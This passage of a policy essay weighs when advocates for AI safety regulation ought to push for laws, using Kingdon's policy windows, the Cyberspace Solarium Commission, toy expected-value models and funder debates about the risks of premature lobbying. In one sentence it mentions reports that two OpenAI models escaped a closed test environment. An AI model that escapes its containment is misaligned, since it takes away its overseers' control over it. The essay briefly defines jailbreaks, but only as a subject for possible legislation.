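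Kingdon called the slow part "softening". Advocates try out their ideas over lunch, circulate papers, give testimony and draft bills, and other people modify the ideas along the way. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), in *Multiple streams analysis*, list what an idea needs to survive this process. It must be technically feasible and tolerably cheap, fit the values of the specialists, and have a reasonable chance of acceptance by the public and elected politicians. Only technical feasibility has much to do with whether the policy would work, so years of softening can make an idea more popular without making it more correct.

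Cairney and Zahariadis add that most windows close before anyone uses them. Disasters do not reliably open them. Signé cites research by Thomas Birkland, who found that a disaster's effect depends on how clear its causes are and whether organised groups are ready to act. A proposal that reaches the agenda may still fail when politicians bargain over the final decision. But some windows are predictable. Cairney reports a quantitative study of Canadian politics that found elections were their most frequent source.

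Kingdon's account is easier to use in hindsight than to test. Cairney complains that most scholars apply it superficially, and it gives no way to calculate how long a window will stay open. The advice to prepare also has exceptions. Cairney notes that some severe crises discredit old ideas and the people who promoted them, and a long-prepared proposal may then be no advantage.

### The Cyberspace Solarium Commission

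In *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, a recent attempt to apply Kingdon to AI, the blogger gabsherm argues that people worried about AI should have proposals and relationships ready before a crisis, as the Cyberspace Solarium Commission did. Congress created the Commission to work out how to defend the United States against serious cyberattacks, and it published 82 recommendations in March 2020. That December, it emerged that hackers had entered US government agencies through tampered updates to SolarWinds software. According to gabsherm, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 then drew heavily on the Commission's recommendations, and the government implemented roughly 80% of them over five years.

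The order of events is right, but the Cyberspace Solarium Commission's biggest success did not depend on the SolarWinds hack. By July 2020 its staff had drafted 54 pieces of legislation (Cyberspace Solarium Commission, *Legislative Proposals*, 2020). On 3 December, about ten days before news of the hack, its co-chairs welcomed that year's defence bill for including 26 of its recommendations (Office of Senator Angus King, *Solarium Co-Chairs Welcome 26 Recommendations in 2021 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2020). The bill became law on 1 January 2021. By the Commission's final count, it contained 27 provisions based on 25 recommendations, including one for a national cyber director in the White House (Cyberspace Solarium Commission, 2021).

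Congress passes a defence act every year, and members can attach other measures to it, so this opportunity was predictable. The Commission was also unusually well placed to use it. Four of its members sat in Congress and steered the recommendations through themselves, according to FDD's *Congress Poised To Enact Unprecedented Cyber Defense Legislation* (2020), an article co-written by an adviser to the Commission.

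Those 27 provisions did not include a law on reporting cyber incidents, although FCW (2020), a government technology magazine, had listed one among the Commission's recommendations that August. The proposal missed that opening but succeeded at a later one. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) links the law to the SolarWinds hack, a ransomware attack on the Colonial Pipeline fuel network, and fears of Russian cyberattacks around the invasion of Ukraine. The Commission's earlier request does not prove that Congress worked from its draft, and the law corresponds to only one of the 82 recommendations.

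The figure of 80% is too high. In the Commission's own follow-up, *2025 Annual Report on Implementation*, Ma and Montgomery (2025) counted 35% of the 82 recommendations as fully implemented and 34% as nearing implementation. The 2024 figures were 48% and 32%, which add up to 80%, but "nearing" includes measures that are only partly in force or have a clear path to approval. Nearly a quarter of the fully implemented recommendations lost that status within a year, during a period of budget and staff cuts. FDD reports that commissions that did not follow a disaster have historically had an average of 31% of their recommendations adopted in full. After five years the Commission was only slightly above that, though the average may not count later reversals.

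A law passed quickly during a policy window can still provide very little protection for years. The reporting duty in the 2022 law has yet to begin. Congress left the details to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which missed its legal deadline and then a target of September 2026, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). According to the National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026), the rule is expected to take effect in early 2027, nearly five years after Congress passed the law.

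The case is good evidence that ready-made text is useful and that a missed opening need not be the last. It is weaker evidence about researchers outside government because, as the blogger acknowledges, the legislation here and in two other examples (the 2008 bank rescue and the surveillance powers passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001) came out of relationships within government. Prepared proposals passed in all three cases, so they cannot show how often such proposals fail.

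### A model with invented numbers

A small model with invented numbers helps show what the decision depends on. A right policy is worth V and a wrong one does harm L. Advocates who act now have a chance p of backing the right policy. Further research raises that chance to q, but there is a chance w that the opening will be gone by then. For simplicity, we assume that advocacy always succeeds while the opening lasts, and that having no policy is worth zero.

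Acting now yields pV − (1−p)L.

Waiting yields (1−w)[qV − (1−q)L].

Suppose the right policy does 100 units of good (V) and a wrong one does 100 units of harm (L), and that the chance of recommending the right policy is 0.6 now (p) and 0.8 after waiting (q). Acting now yields 60 − 40 = 20 on average. Waiting yields 80 − 20 = 60 on average if the opening lasts and nothing if it closes, so its expected value is 60(1 − w), where w is the chance that the opening closes. Waiting is better if w is below two thirds. Because a wrong policy does as much harm as a right one does good, an advocate could think the opening will probably close and still be right to wait.

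If the loss from a mistake, L, is only 20, acting now yields 60 − 8 = 52 and waiting yields 76(1−w), so the threshold falls to about 32%. Research is worth less when mistakes do little harm, so a smaller risk of missing the window justifies acting now. Even if mistakes did no harm, the threshold would be 1 − p/q, or 25%, because a right policy is still better than a useless one. If L is 150, acting now yields nothing, and waiting is better unless the window is certain to close. L is large mainly when a bad policy does serious damage or is hard to undo.

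The thresholds also depend on how much research helps. With V = 100 and p = 0.6, waiting is the better choice when w is below these values:

| Chance of being right after waiting (q) | If a mistake costs 20 | If a mistake costs 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 10% | 33% |
| 0.70 | 19% | 50% |
| 0.80 | 32% | 67% |
| 0.90 | 41% | 75% |

If q rises only from 0.6 to 0.65, waiting to press for an easily reversed measure makes sense only if the opportunity is almost certain to last. Muehlhauser reported a lack of consensus in AI governance in 2021, which suggests that progress in the field could be slow.

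Forecasts about AI can help estimate w, the chance of missing the moment by waiting. If advocates plan to wait five years, Ord's one-in-five chance of transformative AI within that time puts w at about 20% or more, even if governments stay interested throughout. For the commenter who sees a 50% chance of automated AI research within five years, w would be nearer 50%, though that milestone differs slightly from Ord's. With q = 0.8 and the harm from a mistake set at 20, Ord's figure favours waiting, unless something else also threatens the opening, while the commenter's favours acting. Two people can therefore disagree about whether to lobby for a proposal only because they expect the danger at different times. With the harm set at 100, both figures favour waiting.

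### Changing the assumptions

In the basic model advocates either commit or do nothing, but they can also prepare. Suppose that a mistake loses 100 and w is 75%. Waiting idly yields 15, which is worse than the 20 from acting now. If drafting a bill and getting to know committee staff would cut w to 50%, waiting would yield 30. Preparing is then better than acting now if the effort reduces the payoff by less than 10, the difference between 30 and 20. Flynn's advice to prepare for a sudden mobilisation makes sense for this reason, and the Commission's 54 draft proposals were a concrete example of such preparation.

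Outreach can also raise q. Suppose w is 50% and researchers working alone would get q up to 0.7. Waiting then yields 20, no better than acting now. If talking with the people who would run the policy brings q to 0.8, waiting yields 30, so the researchers should start those conversations at once and put off only the commitment to a particular law. But contact can also lower q, if researchers drop the effective parts of a proposal because officials dislike them. Kingdon's concept of softening does not distinguish contact that raises q from contact that lowers it.

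The model also has only one window, but real windows sometimes recur. Let r be the chance that an equally good opening follows a missed one. Waiting fails only if the opening closes and no other comes, so w(1−r) replaces w. If r is 50%, the threshold for w doubles to about 63% for a loss of 20 from a mistake, and waiting is always better for a loss of 100. Cybersecurity has a high r because a defence bill comes up every year. For AI, r again depends on when transformative AI is expected, since someone who expects it within three years cannot count on many more elections. A later opening may also be worse than the missed one because someone else's law may already be in place.

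Some of the model's omissions make acting now look better than it is. Advocacy often fails, and on Kingdon's account it nearly always fails when no window is open, so acting then is little more than preparation. Researchers who wait may also learn that a proposal is bad and drop it, while the advocates in the model always press for something. Other omissions make waiting look better than it is. A good policy adopted five years earlier gives five more years of protection. The model also treats having no policy as neutral, although other people may fill the gap with something harmful. Finally, w and q are not really independent, because an accident that opens a window may also show which policy would have prevented it.

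People who work on AI probably disagree most about w. Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive range from a year or two to a century, and anyone who expects it soon has to assume that few openings remain. People seldom put numbers on q or L, so their disagreements about how much research will clarify and how much damage a bad law would do could be just as large but harder to notice.

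## How premature advocacy can do harm

Advocates can do harm by getting a bad law passed, but also by failing. An official who found one researcher foolish may refuse to see the next, and a failed campaign may still make a neutral subject partisan. In August 2022, people in effective altruism argued over how likely such harms are after Sam Hilton, the former grantee mentioned earlier, complained that the Long-Term Future Fund rarely funded new policy projects. Asya Bergal, who headed the fund, replied in the discussion under *Some concerns about policy work funding and the Long Term Future Fund* that she did have a high bar and stood by it.

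The fund regularly supported research on policy, but Bergal set a much higher bar for projects that interact with policymakers, and could think of three such grants in the previous year. She said these projects might push harmful policies, make key issues partisan, or make people who care about the long-term future seem off-putting, unrealistic or incompetent. They might also take up space, so that later groups have to work through them. Ian David Moss, who knew how at least three funders in the movement made decisions, answered each point the next day. He thought funders tended to overrate the danger of accidental harm, especially from new projects.

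### Harmful laws

A bad proposal does lasting damage only if its advocates misjudge its effects, enough other people support it, and it stays in force after the mistake comes to light. Baum, whose father was an engineer in the nuclear industry, described a possible example in 2019. He said that people widely overestimate the medical harm from radiation, and that this has led governments to hold nuclear power to a much higher standard than other energy sources, especially fossil fuels. If he is right, rules meant to protect health may have kept dirtier fuels in use.

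Moss thought that bad proposals would usually fail for lack of support, a claim he limited to Western democracies. Lobbyists, think tanks, agency staff, journalists and politicians all try to shape a law, and it is almost impossible to pass one without winning over a wide range of them. The need for broad support also waters down good ideas. It is a reasonable defence against proposals that hurt an organised group, but a weaker one against proposals that are useless or harmful in ways that no lobby cares about. The nuclear rules that Baum complained of got through the same process.

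In her rejoinder, Bergal conceded most of this. She agreed that harmful policies and partisanship were very unlikely outcomes for most grants, and added that they tend to go with unusual success at getting things implemented. A funder who turns away the people most able to get laws passed, for fear that they will pass bad ones, therefore also gives up much of the good they could do. It makes more sense to examine the proposal itself.

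### Party politics

An issue becomes partisan when politicians treat a position on it as a sign of party loyalty. One party then has a reason to reject even good proposals, researchers lose access whenever that party governs, and a new majority may repeal what the old one passed. Climate change is the usual example. Baum called it the big exception among global catastrophic risks in American politics, because voters cared about it. Most of the others, including AI at the time, got little attention, which left more room for experts.

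Moss cited the more recent case of Carrick Flynn, who had advised people in a 2017 essay to leave advocacy for later. Flynn ran for the US Congress as a Democrat in 2022, campaigning on effective altruist themes with support from two of the party's largest donors. Moss said that, by the logic of funders who worried about partisanship, the campaign was one of the riskiest things the movement had ever done. Yet he saw almost no sign that it had politicised concern for the long-term future.

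This is weaker evidence than it looks. As Moss acknowledged, Flynn lost the primary, so no Republican had to run against him. Moss was also writing only a few months after the vote. The campaign shows that one party's donors can back a cause loudly without immediately tying it to their party. Four years later, politicians in both parties were expressing alarm about AI. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reported that the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell" and that Bernie Sanders, on the left, was working on a bill to pause AI development.

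### Bad impressions and crowded space

Bergal still had her other two worries. Moss thought a bad impression was fairly easy to avoid, because an incompetent or off-putting leader would not get far and would do little harm beyond wasting the grant. He added that press coverage and credible allies, including several billionaires, would do more to shape officials' opinions. Three months later the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, disgracing its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, one of the movement's main donors. So credible allies can also damage a movement's reputation, probably much more than a small policy project can.

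Bergal replied that people who want to meet policymakers often do get someone's attention, and that this person forms an impression of them whether or not the policy is adopted. She was surely right, since an official can remember who made a proposal without adopting it.

*AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative*, a forum post, describes an advocacy group's web page that could have hurt the group's credibility with officials. The page claimed, roughly, that criminals would more likely than not use AI to hack literally everything, shut down the internet and bring about the collapse of society. The post's author, who acknowledges not being a cybersecurity expert, thought that any expert an official consulted would dismiss the story, because defenders could use the same AI to find and fix flaws first, and attackers have little to gain from shutting down the internet. The group made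 some changes after a conversation, so at least some bad impressions are easy to prevent.

Researchers can also be too careful about how they come across. A commenter on the same post points out that a researcher had already told the House of Commons that AI might kill everyone. The commenter argues that if policymakers then turn to specialists who play down that danger, the policymakers become less worried and more dismissive.

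Moss doubted that one more group could crowd out the rest, because governments have many points of access and already hear from a great many people. Bergal answered that an existing group can deter other advocates who care about the long-term future, because they may assume the subject is covered or feel awkward about not working with that group. She said she had seen this happen to other projects in the movement, but did not name any. A reader in Australia, where groups were thinking of uniting under a shared vision, later asked her for concrete examples and suggested that a single organisation might move more slowly, expose everyone to its scandals and narrow the range of ideas, but nobody in the thread answered.

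The fund also had a higher bar for new organisations than for other projects, because an organisation tends to survive even after its funder decides it is not worth supporting. This precaution is sensible, but an easier one is for the funder to tell the next applicant that the space is still open.

### The cost of saying no

Moss also objected to how funders weighed these dangers. As far as he knew, they seldom spelled out how a project might go wrong, estimated the probability and compared the expected harm with the benefit, and they almost never assessed the risk of not acting. If one group does not seek a policymaker's attention, somebody else will, and it may be someone the funder would much rather the policymaker ignored. Hilton added that refusing to fund a project can make it riskier, for instance by leaving it unable to hire a good communications person, and that a reluctant funder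 can miss an opening like the one COVID created.

Bergal said the fund did not have time to analyze every application quantitatively. She disagreed mainly about the benefits. None of the rejected projects she remembered seemed to have a huge upside, because what they wanted to ask of governments did not seem all that good. They also had some downside because of the particular people or plans. Many of the projects concerned AI, where she thought there were few good concrete requests to make. Muehlhauser broadly agreed with her, and Moss agreed that funders should judge policy projects mainly by their upside.

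So the four harms were not the main reason for most of the rejections. A project that makes poor requests to government is not worth funding, even if it is harmless. Flynn had asked in 2017 whether better requests were available.

Hilton returned to that question in September. He thought there were plenty of good proposals, including some on AI with little downside, and pointed out that none of the applications he knew of had focused on AI. He also said that the parliamentary group the fund had once paid him to work for had brought about roughly one policy change every nine months, at £35,000 each. That is cheap if the changes mattered. But he expected policy work to have only a small effect on existential risks, at least for a while, and Bergal had not been much more pessimistic.

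### Crying wolf

In 2023 many leading AI scientists and company heads signed public warnings about human extinction. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies existential risk at Cambridge, worried that the campaign might have been "too successful too soon". He thought AI that could threaten humanity was most likely more than ten years away, perhaps 20 or 30, but the press was making the danger sound imminent and politicians were staking their reputations on it.

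If he was right about the timing, people in 2028 would have seen AI's benefits and its everyday harms but no catastrophe, and the alarm of 2023 would look a bit silly. Leaders would be harder to persuade just as the real danger began. He did not conclude that the campaign had been a mistake, but he wanted the campaign's leaders to say openly that nobody knew when the danger would come, and to cooperate with researchers studying AI's present harms, who would quite likely look right in five years.

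One reader replied that even if transformative AI took another 20 or 30 years, AI would still be doing impressive things in 2033, so few people would think the warnings had been foolish. Ó hÉigeartaigh called this a strong counterargument. Another reader found it too hopeful, and thought that the more people enjoyed AI without coming to harm, the more they would say doomsayers had delayed something wonderful. This reader thought the most likely alternative was opposition to AI over jobs and misinformation, which might not make AI any safer.

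Events up to late 2026 have gone against the forecast. In September 2022, Hilton wrote that existential risk from AI was outside the range of what British policymakers would discuss. In September 2026, a former British Treasury minister called for a multinational treaty on superintelligence, after Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused it and its rival OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. By Lichtenberg's count, this was at least the fifth prominent resignation or collective warning over safety from the leading AI companies since 2023. Coxon's post still drew more than 100 million views within days, which is not what one would expect if people were tired of such warnings.

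The trend was not smooth, though. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, while Mrinank Sharma's very similar post on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about one million in its first 48 hours. Someone who checked that month might have concluded that the public had stopped paying attention.

It is also unclear how much the earlier warnings contributed to the reaction in September. Lichtenberg notes that American opinion had turned against data centres in February and March, and that 77% of respondents in one survey worried about electricity prices. People already angry with an industry may be more willing to believe the worst of it. He also considers an "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a belief that seems more and more plausible because people keep hearing it, whether or not it is true. Attention gained this way could disappear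 quickly.

More importantly, Ó hÉigeartaigh's forecast was for a world in which AI developed slowly, and it has developed fast. That is largely why the forecast has failed so far, so nobody has yet tested whether an early alarm discredits people when the danger arrives late. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a critic of today's AI systems, still thinks it might, and warns in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that people may not believe the alarm when true AGI arrives.

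### Lobbying before the experts agree

Larks, a pseudonymous author who reviewed AI safety charities for donors, argued in 2019 that lobbying could turn AI experts against regulation. Governments consult outside specialists when making policy on technical subjects, so Larks expected no useful law until leading AI researchers agreed that one was needed. If campaigners push before then, the researchers may see them as ignorant opponents of progress, like the opponents of genetically modified food. Researchers who regard safety rules as a burden to evade will also be harder to persuade to take extra care voluntarily. The only case Larks could think of in which scientists were fairly happy with strict safety rules was nuclear power, where many of the first people to worry had been scientists.

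Baum replied that many nuclear scientists and engineers were unhappy with the rules. He thought research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, was a better example. In 1974, a large group of American microbiologists agreed to suspend such research until they could discuss its safety (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016, *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*). A conference at Asilomar in February 1975 then produced guidelines that most of them accepted. Baum thought the key was that the scientists supported the rules, which is close to what Larks had said.

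But Baum did not accept that policy work in general puts this support at risk. A lot of AI policy harmonises standards, coordinates groups or sets a direction for the field without restricting anybody. Larks's objection therefore applies mainly to restrictive laws, and a researcher who helps a standards body has little reason to worry about it.

Since then, many prominent experts have moved towards supporting regulation. In October 2023, a few months after the campaign that worried Ó hÉigeartaigh, *Managing AI Risks*, a short consensus paper by a group including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, warned of malicious use and an irreversible loss of human control. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing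 AI development.

Such statements are weak evidence of what the average researcher thinks, because people who disagree with them don't sign. Ó hÉigeartaigh suspected in 2023 that most AI researchers were still unconvinced. Progress in AI probably persuaded more of the signatories than any lobbyist did, and the 2026 letter followed reports that two OpenAI models had escaped from a closed test environment. Still, if early lobbying had badly alienated AI researchers, so many of those inside the companies would probably not be asking the government to step in.

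### Rules aimed at something else

Some advocates fear extinction but doubt politicians will take the idea seriously. They may instead ask for a law against AI that helps people make biological weapons, or against "jailbreaks", which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety limits. They hope such a law will slow AI down, or that the contacts they make will be useful later.

*AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative* describes how advocacy could backfire if it produces a law against jailbreaks when the advocates' real concern is something else. Companies could spend billions on preventing jailbreaks, comply with the law and go on building more powerful systems. The advocates would then need a different law, but legislators would think they had already dealt with the problem, and would discover that their advisers had been worried about a different one. People who had agreed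 to wait for AI's economic benefits until companies fixed the jailbreaks would be told to keep waiting for an unrelated reason. The paper favors explaining the real danger from the start and letting convinced politicians find specialists to draft the rules.

One commenter thought advocates could both ask for safety tests and mention extinction. Another argued that even flawed rules establish AI as an industry that needs oversight, and supported this with a calculation. The commenter assumed an 80% chance that AI becomes dangerous slowly, with warnings, and a 20% chance that it happens fast. If modest measures work half the time in the slow case and never in the fast one, they succeed 40% of the time overall, compared with 5% for a drastic approach that is equally likely to work in either case.

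On these numbers, modest measures are the better choice if the slow case has more than a 10% chance. The calculation leaves out the post's main objection, that modest rules might make drastic ones harder to pass. But even if modest rules made drastic ones impossible to pass, the loss would be only five percentage points. The objection is decisive only for someone who thinks modest rules almost never prevent a catastrophe, as the author did at the time. The author later added a note that the post was still useful but no longer fully reflected their views, and didn't explain what had changed.

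The post contains no example of a real law that had this effect. If advocates refuse to ask for narrow rules, other people may pass them anyway. In the summer of 2026 the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, one from each party, moved to pause or restrict data centres after local opposition. Restrictions like these may slow AI a little, but companies can avoid them by building elsewhere.

### Warnings that make a technology attractive

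Researchers who warn a government that a technology is dangerous also reveal that it is powerful, and defence officials may decide to get it first. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could set off a chain reaction and an enormous explosion. According to Bostrom and colleagues, he at first resolved to tell nobody. He changed his mind when war broke out, because Germany was probably working on a bomb, and he confided in colleagues, which started the British atomic bomb project. He later decided that he had overestimated the German threat.

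Marcus thinks something similar has happened with AI, where talk of imminent AGI made governments want the technology and begin using unreliable systems in war. It is hard to tell how much the warnings contributed, because AI companies were advertising the same abilities to the same governments. Nobody was selling atomic bombs in 1939, so Rotblat's disclosure probably made more of a difference.

### When any one group can act, and when any one adviser can veto

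Rotblat could act without anyone's permission. Bostrom and colleagues argue that when each member of a well-meaning group can act alone, the group will act too often, because the decision falls to whoever most overestimates the value of acting. They call this the unilateralist's curse, and it can occur even when nobody is selfish or biased. In the mid-nineteenth century, for example, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia, and for years almost nobody did. Then in 1859 one landowner imported a dozen or two, thinking they would do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

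Suppose five groups are independently deciding whether to go ahead with a project that would be harmful, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly approving it. The chance that all five hold back is 0.8^5, or 33%, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is 67%. For N groups that each have a chance p of making the mistake, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

The formula assumes that the groups make their mistakes independently. Groups that read the same forums and share the same funders will tend to be wrong together, which lowers the figure towards 20%. The formula also assumes that one group can do the damage alone. One group can publish dangerous information or offend a minister, but passing a law needs many people's agreement, as Moss pointed out. The curse is therefore a better argument for caution about disclosures and first impressions than about legislation.

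Bostrom and colleagues propose several remedies. The groups can share their reasoning, each can ask what it would believe if it knew it was the most optimistic, or they can vote and abide by the result even if they still disagree. In the example, a majority vote would cut the chance of going ahead by mistake from 67% to about 6%.

One objection to deferring to peers is that a lot of progress has come from people who defied theirs, such as Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. Bostrom and colleagues suspect that people remember the successes better than the failures. But they concede that where a group is already biased against acting alone, their advice would make the bias worse. Hilton believed that funders of policy work were too reluctant to act, and if he was right, telling them to defer to one another would not help.

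The same problem arises in reverse when any one person can block a project. Hilton had heard the worry that a fund manager who knew little about policy might consult several outside experts and drop any project that one of them opposed, but did not know whether any fund worked this way. If five advisers have vetoes and each is 20% likely to reject a good project by mistake, they will block it 67% of the time. Habryka replied that the Long-Term Future Fund rarely asked more than one or two experts, though perhaps more for policy than for other subjects, and that in policy and biosecurity a negative opinion probably meant no grant. With two advisers, the chance of blocking a good project falls to 36%. Both figures assume that advisers make mistakes independently, which may be roughly right, since Bergal had found that policy people disagreed surprisingly often about which projects were good.

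Vetoes also stop bad projects, of course. If each adviser recognises a bad project 80% of the time, the results are as follows:

| Who decides | Good projects blocked | Bad projects blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One adviser | 20% | 80% |
| Two advisers, either can veto | 36% | 96% |
| Three advisers, any can veto | 49% | 99% |
| Five advisers, any can veto | 67% | over 99.9% |
| Three advisers, majority decides | 10% | 90% |

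Adding a third adviser with a veto blocks another 3% of the bad projects but also another 13% of the good ones. A majority vote among three advisers blocks more bad projects and fewer good ones than a single adviser does, but it lets through more bad projects than two advisers with vetoes. Vetoes therefore make sense when a bad project could do severe and permanent damage, and majority votes are better in most other cases.

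*Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption* (2026), a paper on how companies make strategic decisions, argues that a group that requires unanimity is far more averse to risk than the same group would be if any member could approve a project. At the Long-Term Future Fund, one enthusiastic manager could get a project funded, but if the project involved policy, one doubtful expert could probably block it. The small number of policy grants may therefore reflect the fund's procedure as well as its managers' opinions.

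### Which harms last

The harms differ a lot in how hard they are to undo and in how much evidence there is for them:

| Harm | Can it be undone? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A government pursues the dangerous technology | Hardly ever | Rotblat's case, but for AI mostly assertion |
| A bad law passes | With difficulty, since laws that pass narrowly often last for decades | Strong on how long laws last, thin on how often this field's advocates cause bad ones |
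| The issue becomes partisan | With difficulty | Climate change as an analogy, with Flynn's campaign as weak evidence against |
| A narrow rule gets in the way of a broader one | Sometimes, by amending the law | A plausible scenario without a real case |
| Early alarm discredits later warnings | Probably, if the danger becomes visible | For AI, events have gone the other way so far |
| Experts turn against regulation | Probably, but slowly | Many prominent AI experts have moved the other way |
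| Officials get a bad impression | Usually, if only a few officials are involved | Practitioners' reports |
| A weak group takes up the space | Yes, if a funder supports a second group | Bergal's observation, without a named case |

The evidence is thin partly because much of this work is private. Habryka said nearly all applicants for policy grants asked the fund not to publish a write-up, because publicity usually harms such projects. Outsiders therefore cannot count the failures, and the lack of well-known disasters is only mildly reassuring.

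The two harms that are hardest to undo come from pressing for a specific law and from telling governments what a technology could do for whoever gets it first. Giving a knowledgeable outsider a veto before either step is worthwhile, even though it will sometimes stop a good project. An introductory meeting doesn't need this check, because the worst likely result is one unimpressed official, and a veto would mostly prevent useful conversations.

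## Outreach that does not depend on settled strategy

Advocates can make modest requests that fall between an introductory meeting and a campaign for a specific law, such as asking a government to keep a better list of the disasters it might face. In 2017, Flynn made an exception for a few robust recommendations. Hilton went much further in 2022. He thought good proposals were plentiful and pointed to a database of more than 250.

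Proposals are easy to produce, but it is harder to tell which ones are worth asking for while the large questions are still open. The Future of Humanity Institute reported that twenty academics and policymakers at a two-day workshop came up with more than 140 objectives for reducing existential risk, and that the groups' lists overlapped so little that there were probably many more to find.

### A definition and a test

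A low-regret recommendation is a proposal that looks worthwhile under most plausible answers to the open strategic questions, and that does only small or reversible damage under the rest. "Worthwhile" here means better than not adopting the proposal, after counting money, staff time and side effects. The test has three steps:

1. List the open questions that could change the proposal's value, with the plausible answers to each.
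2. Ask whether the proposal would still be worth its cost under each answer.
3. Where it would not, ask how much harm it would do and how easily a government could reverse it.

A proposal fails if a plausible answer makes it seriously harmful and hard to undo.

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) did something like the second step for European AI policy. It tested policy options against five scenarios, including an arms race between the United States and China, a market dominated by a few companies, and international cooperation. It kept twenty options that did well in all five, though these could still do badly in a future the scenarios didn't cover.

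The third step matters because people disagree about how much evidence a government needs before it acts. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) quotes seventeen researchers who want strong evidence of a risk before "highly committal policy", and warns against setting the standard of evidence too high. The two positions are compatible if the evidence required rises with the commitment. A government can start a pilot scheme on a reasonable suspicion, but should require stronger evidence before passing a law that will probably last for decades.

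Some proposals do not require settling which catastrophic risk is largest. In *All-Hazards Policy for Global Catastrophic Risk*, a 2023 report for GCRI, Sepasspour recommends policies that address many catastrophes at once, as emergency planners already do for ordinary disasters. Advocates of such a policy still need to know whether it works.

### Four proposals that mostly pass

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge wrote a series of policy papers for national governments. The first covers only how to understand the risks better, by improving risk management, making longer-term decisions, studying extreme risks as a group, forecasting emerging issues better and increasing scientific expertise. CSER argued that officials could start on this without waiting for structural reform.

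Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther (2021), in *Future Proof*, made more specific proposals to the UK government and gave costs for many of them. They published the report through the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. They did so while memories of COVID were fresh because they expected public support for such measures to fade. Hilton wrote the report's section on risk management.

Ord and colleagues proposed that the government improve its national risk assessment by including the unlikely and distant risks it had been leaving out, and by rating how vulnerable the country was to each. The most recent public register had estimated that a new infectious disease other than influenza might kill up to 100 people. A fuller list would help ministers whichever risk turns out to be the largest, and the next edition can correct any mistakes. The proposal clearly doesn't depend on settled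 strategy, though listing risks does not by itself prevent them.

A second proposal gave named people responsibility for extreme risks. Departments would have units of two to six civil servants to manage the risks in their area. A Chief Risk Officer would check their plans and hold ministers to account, and an independent institute would audit the whole system. Together with the better assessment, this would cost £8.3 million a year. The proposal also passes, but the institute's endowment would make it harder to reverse. The endowment is meant to stop future governments from cutting the institute's budget, but it would also protect a badly designed institute.

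The third was a £1.5 million scheme to place AI specialists in Parliament and the civil service. This looks useful whether AI advances gradually or suddenly, and people who disagree about that support the general idea. In November 2025, two groups of forecasters published a joint article in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. One group expects AI to transform the world within a decade, and the other expects gradual change, like the change earlier technologies brought. Both want governments to become better at tracking the industry.

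Only some forms of pandemic preparedness can be recommended before strategy is settled. Britain's preparations before COVID relied on the wrong assumption that the next pandemic would be influenza, and they included no plan for a lockdown. Ord and colleagues proposed making one body responsible for all biological threats, natural or man-made, at about £1 million a year. They also proposed a £3 million prize for software to help doctors use metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a patient's sample and compares it with known pathogens. Sequencing could flag an unknown virus in the first few patients without anyone having to guess the virus in advance.

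### One that looks safe and fails

*Future Proof* also proposed spending about £35 million a year on free computing power for researchers working on AI safety and socially beneficial uses of AI. The proposal is more open to objection than that description suggests, because its list of uses included open-source alternatives to commercial AI models, and anyone could download those.

Whether that is good depends on a question Flynn had listed as open: whether a world with many powerful AI developers is safer than one with few. If it is more dangerous, public money would be adding to the danger, and nobody can recall a model once people have copied it. The fund as described therefore fails the second and third steps, at least if it pays for models near the leading edge. It might never have paid for such models on £35 million a year, in which case the harm would have been small. The government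 could also fix the problem by dropping that one use, since the other listed uses, such as safety research and audits of commercial systems, pass the test. The test therefore has to cover the details of a proposal as well as its title.

### The parliamentary group

The best-documented early attempt at this is the All-Party Parliamentary Group (APPG) for Future Generations. An APPG is a club of British MPs and peers interested in a subject. It has no formal powers, and outsiders often pay for its staff. Cambridge students founded this one in October 2017 with help from CSER. From March 2019 Hilton ran it with Caroline Baylon, and Natasha Brian joined them in 2020. They held events, wrote briefings and speeches for members, and researched how the government handles risk. Membership grew from 23 in March 2019 to 108 in June 2021.

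Hilton's estimate of one policy change every nine months, at £35,000 each, comes from two reports. The APPG for Future Generations spent £38,000 in the 15 months to May 2020 and claimed one significant impact, a House of Lords committee on risk management. The group argued in *APPG on Future Generations impact report* that the committee alone suggested it was cost-effective. *APPG for Future Generations Impact Report 2020 − 2021* (Brian and Hilton, 2021) reported spending of £63,500 over the next 13 months and claimed two more changes: a government commitment to review how it assessed risks, and a plan for a Future Generations Commissioner in Scotland. That makes three changes for £101,500 in 28 months, or about one every nine months at about £34,000 each.

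Two of the three "changes" were promises. Brian and Hilton rated each change low, medium or high according to how far it advanced the group's goals. They then estimated the group's share of all the useful work that outsiders had done to bring the change about (attribution) and the chance that the change would not have happened without the group (the counterfactual).

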